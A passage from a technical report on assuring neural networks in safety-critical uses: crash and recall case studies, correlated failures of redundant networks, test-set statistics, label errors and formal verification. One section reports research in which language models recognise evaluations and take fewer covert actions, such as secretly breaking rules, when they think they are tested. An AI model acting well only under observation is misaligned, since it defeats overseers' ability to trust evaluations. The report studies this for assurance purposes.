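| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, which left plenty of time to stop. At 44 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in roughly 28 metres.

Each time the system changed its classification of a walking woman, it was left with only her latest position. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so the system repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a class long enough to build up a new history, it combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

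The system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Even if the system had classified her correctly, it would not have assigned her an explicit goal there. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The system did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it would have required harder or more sudden braking than the design allowed. Uber was worried about violent braking after false alarms, so the system held back its braking for one second in such emergencies. It then gave an audible warning and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down while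 her phone streamed a television show.

The wrong and changing classes were recognition errors. The NTSB does not say that the program that made them was a neural network, so the collision does not prove that a network failed. The rest of the system turned these errors into a failure to brake, because engineers had chosen to discard the history, to give some objects no goal and to delay emergency braking. Uber had also cut the operators in each test car from two to one.

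A better classifier would have corrected only part of the problem. If the system had kept all the recorded positions, it could have calculated that something was moving steadily across the road, whatever its class. Forsberg and colleagues similarly argue that detecting an obstacle on a runway and classifying it wrongly is much better than not detecting it.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. It also ran a simulation that replayed the crash data through a revised version, and reported that the new software would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The revised version contained other changes too, so the simulation cannot show how much each correction contributed.

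All of Uber's Volvo test cars ran the same software at the time, so any of them would have had the same fault.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

A whole fleet of current driverless taxis can share one fault, although Uber's 2018 test software is a poor guide to them. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), estimates that 100% of them had the defect. A manufacturing defect in 1% of the fleet would have affected about 31 vehicles.

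A Waymo vehicle that had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights could drive on before the lights went out. The software already had features to keep the vehicles from delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo, the problem appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With this release, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting vehicle was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the waiting vehicle drove on.

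Waymo's filing does not mention a neural network, so it does not show whether the fault came from a network's structure, data or training run. It describes an older feature that became dangerous when another part of the software changed. Whatever tests Waymo ran before the release did not prevent the fault from reaching the fleet.

The first known event was on 22 September 2025. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. It installed a correction on every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November, before formally announcing the recall. A shared software fault is easier to correct than a worn part in one respect, because the company can send the same update to every vehicle.

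But Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, Texas, including at least four after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked on 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported Waymo's answer that it had received no citations since March.

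The same visible behaviour can have different causes. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Because a person gave the wrong answer, the incident does not by itself show that the original fault survived the update. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it had not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

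The school-bus recall is one of several. Waymo had already recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, again with an estimated 100% affected (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). In June 2026 it announced another recall, of up to 3,871 units, because the software might let vehicles enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

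### Why a second network may fail too

Engineers often protect a system from a failing part by adding another, and this also works for some failures of neural networks. The chips that run large networks have a lot of memory, where a passing disturbance can corrupt a stored value. Forsberg and colleagues describe running three copies of a network and taking a majority vote, so that two intact copies outvote a corrupted one. They also describe a method that needs less computation, in which a small second network checks the large one's output for signs of such errors. But three copies that all work as designed have the same defect domain, so voting doesn't change the result.

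The developer could instead use two networks with different weights. Suppose each fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of inputs. But if the second network fails on 60% of the inputs where the first fails, both fail on 0.6% of inputs, 60 times as many.

Eckhardt and Lee explained this effect for ordinary software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version of a program fails on input x. This is the difficulty of x. If programmers develop two versions independently, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability of joint failure is

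E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The probability that two independently developed versions both fail on a randomly chosen input is the product of their failure rates plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the versions fail together more often than relays that fail independently. Networks trained with independently chosen seeds satisfy the assumption of independent development, because the seed of one network has no influence on the other.

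The numbers above fit a simple case. Suppose one input in 60 is hard, with a difficulty of 0.6, and the networks never fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.6/60 = 1%, and the rate of joint failure is 0.36/60 = 0.6%. If wrong networks all give the same answer, a majority vote among three networks fails slightly more often than a single network. On a hard input, the probability that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, so the vote fails on 0.648/60, or 1.08%, of all inputs. Voting reduces failures on inputs that most versions get right but increases them on inputs that most versions get wrong.

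Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level because the versions failed together much more often than independent versions would.

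In two studies, networks that differed only in their random choices also shared roughly half or more of their errors. Two of Summers and Dinneen's networks, each wrong on about 10% of images, disagreed on 10.7%. If both were wrong on a share J of the images, exactly one was wrong on 2(10% − J). The networks disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so this share cannot exceed 10.7%, and J must be at least 4.65%. If the errors were independent, J would be about 1%. The second network was thus wrong on at least 46% of the images the first got wrong. The same calculation for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, with 5.6% errors and about 5% disagreement, gives at least 55%.

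Different data or structures can do better if they make different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to this case in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). If the two methods of development have difficulties θ and φ, the probability of joint failure is

E[θφ] = E[θ]E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ)

The covariance measures how much the inputs that are hard for one network are also hard for the other. In the earlier example, if only half of each network's hard inputs are also hard for the other, joint failures fall from 0.6% to 0.3%. If none are, joint failures disappear, which is better than if the networks failed independently. But training the networks on data from different airports will not reduce joint failures in snow if neither training set contains any snow.

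*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The 60% in the example above is a different measure, how often the second network fails when the first does. Models with the same architecture or from the same company had more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when both differed. A developer who pairs two of the best available models therefore cannot assume that using different makers provides much protection, and has to measure how often the models fail together on the intended task.

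The second channel can do a different job from the first network or use different input. Forsberg and colleagues propose separate monitors for separate dangers, such as unfamiliar inputs or missed objects. They also expect a bad-weather landing system to need several kinds of sensor, because no single kind can see through snow, fog and heavy rain.

The Volvo in Tempe had a system from the manufacturer that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize commands from one system over the other. After the collision, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which commands would take priority, so that both systems could run together.

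## What a test set can and cannot show

Suppose a runway detector gives the right answer for all 10,000 images in its test set. Its failure probability p on images of this kind may still be above zero. If the images are independent, the probability that it gets all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can ask how large p could be before a clean result became surprising. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

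p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, the upper bound on its failure probability is 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A network with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that this particular network's failure probability has a 95% chance of being below the bound. If 100 developers each tested a network with a failure probability of 3 in 10,000 on that many images, about five of them would see no failures.

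The bound rises quickly once failures appear:

| Failures in n images | Upper bound on p at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |

To support a failure probability of one in ten million, the developer must test the network on about 30 million independent images without a failure. Butler and Finelli worked out what such targets mean for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same formula requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would still take about 340 years.

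Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what can be predicted from a test with no failures. If an assessor starts with no preference among the possible values of p, then after n demands without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next t demands is (n + 1)/(n + t + 1). When t equals n, this is about one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has roughly an even chance of running for another year without failing, so a test can support confidence only about a period not much longer than the test itself.

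An assessor who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more than the test alone supports. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference for this. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure probability p is at most 1 in 10,000, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. After 1,000 demands without a failure, that belief gives at least an 88% chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures, compared with about 50% from the test alone. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the belief, so the developer has to justify it with evidence about how the network was built and checked.

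### How many independent images a video contains

Test images often come from video, and neighbouring frames are nearly the same. Suppose the 10,000 images are 100 clips of 100 frames each. If the detector fails on one frame of a clip, it will probably fail on the next frame too. Let ρ be the correlation between failures on two frames of the same clip, and m the number of frames per clip. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent images that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate, is

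n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to 10,000/90.1, or about 111, independent images, so the bound on p rises from 0.03% to about 2.7%. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a guide when there are no failures, but it gives sensible results at the extremes, counting each clip once when ρ is 1 and every frame when ρ is 0.

The developer also can't measure ρ from a test without failures, and has to estimate it from an earlier version that did fail or make a cautious guess. Zhao and colleagues report a belief among reliability researchers that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but want it studied further. The assumption may be reasonable for a nuclear plant's shutdown system, which responds to widely separated events, but it would be risky for video, where a single rare condition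 can fill a whole clip.

Landing clips in a test set can also depend on each other. If a crew filmed them all in one week at one airport, they share the season, the runway markings and probably the camera. The developer may then have something closer to a single example than to many independent ones.

### An obstacle detector for freight trains

Researchers at the University of Bremen and their colleagues have worked through these calculations for a driverless freight train that looks for obstacles with cameras. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from a network that misses about 4% of obstacles, which they regard as typical even after thorough training. They want 99.9% confidence that the true miss rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the measured one. The margin of error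 for a measured rate p̂ is

e = 1/(2n) + 3.09 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

and keeping it below 0.001 takes 367,702 independent images of obstacles.

A miss rate of 4% sounds far too high for a safety system. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, make it acceptable by combining six recognisers. They arrange them in three modules of two, and the train brakes if any module disagrees with the others, so in the main calculation it fails to brake only when all six miss the obstacle. If the misses are independent, that happens with probability 0.04⁶, about 4 in a billion. They assume two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, which gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures an hour. The limit they adopt is 10⁻⁷, the rate associated with SIL 3. (For a single module, the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip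 does not affect the result for the whole system.)

Whether the system meets the limit depends more on whether the six recognisers miss obstacles independently than on how often each one misses. If their misses were independent, each could miss 10% of obstacles and the system would still meet the limit, but much of the evidence on networks in this report gives reason to doubt that independence. If one obstacle in 100 is hard enough for all six to miss, the rate of joint misses becomes 8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, more than 8,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, all six may miss together on at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss, far more than the 367,702 images needed to measure one recogniser.

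Gleirscher and colleagues propose a check. For each image, they would identify the pixels essential to each recogniser's answer, then test statistically whether the two sets are independent. If they are not, the developer would retrain the network on other data or change its structure. They also suggest that one recogniser in each pair should use conventional image processing instead of a network. Both steps may help, but the recognisers' misses can still be correlated even if their pixels are independent. For example, one recogniser might rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its colour, and snow can hide both.

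### Weighting the test by what happens in use

Even a perfectly measured miss rate applies only to the mixture of obstacles in the test. Suppose 90% of the test obstacles are vehicles on level crossings, of which the network misses 2%, and 10% are fallen trees, of which it misses 22%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. If a train then runs through a forest where 60% of the obstacles are trees, the rate is

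0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 22% = 14%

The network is the same, but its miss rate has risen from 4% to 14%. At that rate, the six-recogniser system fails 6 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, six times the limit, even if all the misses are independent.

This reweighting requires the operational profile and a failure rate for each kind of input. Zhao and colleagues point out that the weighted sum is the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. They also describe changes in the profile as a major challenge for every argument based on field experience. For example, a timetable change that sends the train through the forest could invalidate a previously correct figure.

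*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) applies the idea on a much finer scale. It divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the network gets them wrong, and combines the two estimates. The method assumes that all inputs in a cell have the same right answer. The cells are easy to draw in the paper's running example, which has two input numbers, but an image can have thousands. Even for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, splitting each pixel's range in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells.

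Kinds of input that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. Peleska and colleagues think that varying the obstacles in ways that people consider different is not enough to make test images independent, because the network may group them differently. They call this the crucial problem of simple sampling. They instead sort images into classes based on the network's answers. Two images belong to the same class if a path of gradually changing images connects them and the network's answer stays the same along it. The developer then keeps testing until every known class has appeared.

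They tried the first part on handwritten digits, treating 0, 1 and 2 as obstacles, and found five classes besides the errors. They calculated the amount of testing from invented figures, because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed at the time. Their example has 330 classes of error, each containing 0.012% of images. A particular class turns up about once in 8,250 images, but seeing all 330 takes about 52,600 images on average. They settled on five batches of 90,000, or 450,000 images.

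If no new class appears in those 450,000 images, then by the 3/n formula any single class still missing probably makes up less than about 7 images in a million. That reasoning holds only for images from the same collection. If nobody photographed a fallen tree, fallen trees have a probability of zero in the collection, however often they block the line.

### Slices and hidden stratification

A slice is a group of inputs that share a property, such as fog or camera type, and that the developer evaluates separately. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show how much performance on slices can differ from the average. They trained a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on a large collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in the validation images it detected.

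| Conditions | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The fog slice contains only 22 people, too few to affect the average but enough to reveal a weakness. If the detector found 65% of people in fog, it would find five or fewer of 22 in less than one in 10,000 tests. This assumes that the sightings are independent, which they may not be, because several people can appear in the same photograph.

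Herd and colleagues estimate a rate and its uncertainty for each slice of the test set, then weight the slices by how often they occur. Because the weights came from the same images, the overall rate matched the one from pooling all the results. But the uncertainty mass, their measure of how much uncertainty remains given the data, was 15 to 25 times as large as with pooling, depending on the type of object. Pooling treats the whole set as one kind of trial, so thousands of clear-day images make the result look precise even for fog. The method depends on correct labels for the conditions. When the researchers moved some clear-day results into the fog slice, the detector appeared to do better in fog.

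Small slices can also make a bad network look good. If the detector misses 20% of runways under snow and the test set has 10 such images, the chance that it misses none is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To support a miss rate below 1% on any slice, the developer needs about 300 independent images of it. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and 300 images of each would total 307,200.

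The developer also has to know which slices to measure. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues described this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). Their clearest example supports Zech and colleagues' warning about chest tubes. A network that detected collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without one, who most needed a diagnosis. The label "collapsed lung" covered both groups, so nobody could see the difference until someone labelled the tubes in the images.

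Automatic slice discovery tries to find such groups without labels. A program represents each test image as a list of numbers, often the internal values of another network, so that similar images have similar lists. It then looks for clusters in which errors are unusually common, and some methods describe each cluster in words. To test these methods, researchers plant known faults in networks and count how many the program recovers. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues planted 1,235 faults and recovered 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. *LADDER* (2025), which uses a language model to propose what the errors have in common, reports better results than earlier methods on six sets of natural and medical images. These results show how the methods compare with each other, but not what share of the unknown faults in a new product they would find.

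Any search through many slices will also produce false alarms. Suppose a network has the same 5% error rate everywhere and a developer examines 100 slices of 20 images. One or two of them will show an error rate of 20% or more by chance. Before retraining the network, the developer should collect new images of each suspicious slice and check whether the errors recur.

### Test sets that share the training set's gaps

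Developers often collect one large set of examples and divide it at random. The test set then has the same gaps as the training set. If no crew flew in snow, neither set contains snow, and a perfect score is no evidence that the network works in snow. Shortcuts that work in the training set, such as recognising the hospital in the pneumonia study, also work in the test set. A test set made this way cannot distinguish two functions that agree on every example in the collection, just as a test at x = 0.5 could not distinguish the ReLU network from the cosine one.

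Random division is especially misleading for video. If the developer puts a random 20% of the frames from 100 clips into the test set, almost every test frame has near-copies in the training set, so a network that has memorised the clips will do well. Putting whole clips, flights or airports into one set or the other removes this advantage and usually gives a lower, more realistic score.

Repeated use weakens a test set in another way. Suppose a developer sees only the scores on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, not the answers. The developer submits 101 sets of random guesses, reverses every set that scores below half, and takes a majority vote on each question. The vote will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other, because each score contains a little information about this test's answers and the vote combines it. Developers do the same thing less deliberately when they keep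 the changes that raise the test score. A developer who corrects a network after it fails a test cannot claim the 3/n bound when it passes the same test, because the test images helped to shape the network.

### The second ImageNet test set

Researchers had been comparing networks on the same ImageNet images for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the scores would hold on new images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing networks on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

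Recht and colleagues concluded that networks scored lower on the new images because these were slightly harder, not because researchers had overused the old test sets. If researchers had been tuning their networks to the old images, recent improvements should have partly disappeared on the new ones. Instead, the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each gain on an old set corresponded to a larger gain on the new one.

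*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of that difficulty to a statistical mistake. To match the two sets, Recht's team had asked several people whether each image fitted its label and selected new images with similar rates of agreement. A rate based on a few people is noisy. An image that 60% of people would accept sometimes gets eight votes out of ten, and in a pool with many mediocre images, a good share of those with eight votes got them by chance. The new images were therefore less clear than their measured rates suggested. After correction for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

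Years of reusing a test set did little to change the ranking of networks, which is fairly good news for anyone using it to compare them. The results are less reassuring for a safety argument, which depends on the error rate itself. Experts who tried to copy a test set using the original instructions unintentionally changed the measured error rate by more than 10 percentage points.

### Wrong answers in the test

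The answers recorded as correct in a test set can also be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mislabelled examples in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure was at least 6% for ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set.

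If 6% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect network scores 94%. A network that gets 1% of the correctly labelled images wrong but reproduces half of the wrong labels scores 96%. A worse network can score higher in practice too, because the researchers found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. Such a test also cannot support a claim of one error in 1,000, however many images it contains, until someone has checked the labels to that standard.

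Those findings are five years old, but more recent tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and AI companies used it for several years to compare language models. A model writes a fix for a program, and automatic tests check whether it works. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

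At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, therefore had faulty tests. A model that solved every problem properly could have lost points on all 82, while a model that remembered the published solutions could have passed. An audit that starts from the problems models failed can reveal tests that reject good answers, but it is unlikely to reveal tests that accept bad ones, which are more dangerous in a safety system.

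### Language models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a network behaving the same way during the test and afterwards, but test inputs are rarely identical to real ones. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

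A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

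Suppose a model recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The test will show a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate there will be 5%. A larger test of the same kind will only measure the 1% more precisely. The cue works like the metal marker on the chest X-rays, except that it distinguishes tests from real use rather than one hospital from another. Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from records of it, although a model may still detect whatever they had to change. Both studies used models from 2025, and a better model will probably need fewer cues to recognise a test.

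### Building a test set on purpose

Developers can avoid some of these problems by deciding what a test set should contain before they collect it. Sahu and Carlan describe a four-step procedure for their defect-based approach. First, the developer chooses a measure of data quality and identifies which kind of defect it can expose. Second, if the test set falls short on that measure, the developer collects or generates more examples. Third, the developer runs the network on the new examples. A drop in performance indicates that they are difficult enough to be useful. Fourth, the developer can repeat the process with another measure aimed at a different defect.

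One measure of a test set checks which pairs of conditions its images cover. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 full combinations but only 180 pairs, such as "snow present, low sun absent". Six well-chosen images can cover all 180. This makes it easy to find untested pairs, such as snow together with low sun. But one image per pair can't show that the network is reliable in those conditions. A network that misses 20% of runways in snow and low sun will still get a single image right four times out of five.

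A program that suggests missing combinations will also suggest strange ones. Sahu and Carlan give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They want developers to consider how likely a combination is and how hard it would be to record. For inputs that remain untested, they recommend a monitor that withholds the network's output when an input looks unfamiliar. Errors that get past the monitor give some indication of the remaining risk.

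A developer cannot estimate a failure rate directly from examples chosen because they are difficult. If the developer keeps only images that lower the score, a failure rate of 30% on those images reflects how hard the developer searched. A test set for finding faults therefore needs different selection rules from one for estimating how often they occur.

The developer can still give rare conditions extra weight in a test set designed for measurement, as long as the images within each condition are a random sample. Suppose 1% of landings are on snow. A test set of 10,000 independent images in natural proportions contains 100 of snow, and even if the network gets them all right, its failure rate on snow could be 3%. If the same total is split into 5,000 images of snow and 5,000 of other conditions, and the network gets them all right, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.06% for each group.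 The bound for snow is then 50 times lower, while the bound for other conditions is only about twice as high. To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer weights the snow result by 0.01 and the other by 0.99.

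## What can be established by analysing the network itself

Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. A finished network is a formula with known numbers, so a developer can also analyse it and try to draw conclusions about untested inputs. This works best for small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning.

### Structural coverage

When engineers test ordinary safety software, they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code the tests execute. If no test executes a line, either a test is missing or the line does something not covered by any requirement. The most critical aircraft software also needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

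The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and apply the activation function, and it performs the same steps for every input. Suppose the only branch in the door monitor's code returns a unit's sum if it is above zero and zero otherwise. With readings of (0, 1), the first hidden unit's sum is 1 and the second's is 0, so a single test executes both sides of the branch. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can achieve 100% coverage of a network. The branches in ordinary software contain the programmer's decisions, but a network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

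Researchers therefore proposed measuring the activity of the units instead. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. On a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, three networks had neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%, so the measure can at least show that some units stayed inactive. But coverage varies greatly with the network and the inputs. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs were enough to reach almost 100% coverage.

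*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several finer measures. One takes the range of values each unit produced on the training data, divides it into k sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts values outside that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also covers a version of MC/DC for networks.

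The door monitor shows why such measures can miss a fault. The readings (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give its hidden units the same values, 1 and 0. The output is therefore 1 in both cases, which is right for (0, 1), the broken sensor, but wrong for (0.5, 0.5), the half-open door. Once a test has used (0, 1), no measure based on the hidden units can identify the half-open door as a new case. Neuron coverage is even easier to satisfy, because the single test (1, 1) activates both units and produces the correct output.

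Experiments also found that coverage was a weak guide. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between the two, and *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* found new misbehaviour after neuron coverage had reached 100%. These results are seven years old, but they concern the same basic measures that *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still describes.

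Coverage may be more useful for guiding a search. *DeepXplore* looked for inputs on which several networks disagreed, while trying to activate units that earlier tests had left inactive. If two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the search needs no labels. However, it cannot find errors that all the networks share, and separately trained networks share many.

### Proving a property for every input

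Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For example, a developer might want to prove that the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the distance of x from zero, never outputs more than 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers:

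| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first row leaves the property undecided. Its upper bound of 2 is more than 1.5, but an output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats the two units as independent. Splitting the range of x at zero, where the units switch on and off, excludes it. The last two rows together cover every x and give the true output range, 0 to 1, so the property holds.

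Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

Many of the cases are impossible or irrelevant. In the example, there are four combinations of on and off for the two units, but the units can never both be on. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, uses this to avoid checking every case separately. It searches for a counterexample, here an x between −1 and 1 with an output above 1.5. It treats the number entering each ReLU and the number leaving it as separate variables, lets them be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function, and corrects the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into its on and off cases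 only when these corrections do not produce an answer. The property is false if the search finds an input that satisfies all the conditions, and proved if every case leads to a contradiction.

Newer programs also use tighter bounds. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the output, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), cannot exceed 1, and the proof needs no splitting. This works because both bounds depend on x, which cancels when they are added.

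### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was designed as a set of lookup tables that take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), neural networks that approximate the tables need about 3 MB.

*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists seven quantities that determine the advice. Two of them, the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine intervals), select one of 45 networks. The other five are that network's inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. It scores five options,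 "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write requirements as inequalities. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that the system always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never gives that advice if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes would not alter the advice.

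Other properties failed, including property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest (worst) score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) counts 34 networks that violate this property and so order an unnecessary turn. A developer can use a counterexample, an input for which the property fails, to correct the network and then verify it again. The original training data were unavailable, so the paper compares each repaired network with the original on more than 24 million other inputs to see how much the repair changed.

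In 2017, some of these checks took days and others never finished. By 2026, three programs could each settle all 186 standard checks, with a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved that the networks pass 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47, about a quarter of the total, although Katz and colleagues describe the networks as an early prototype.

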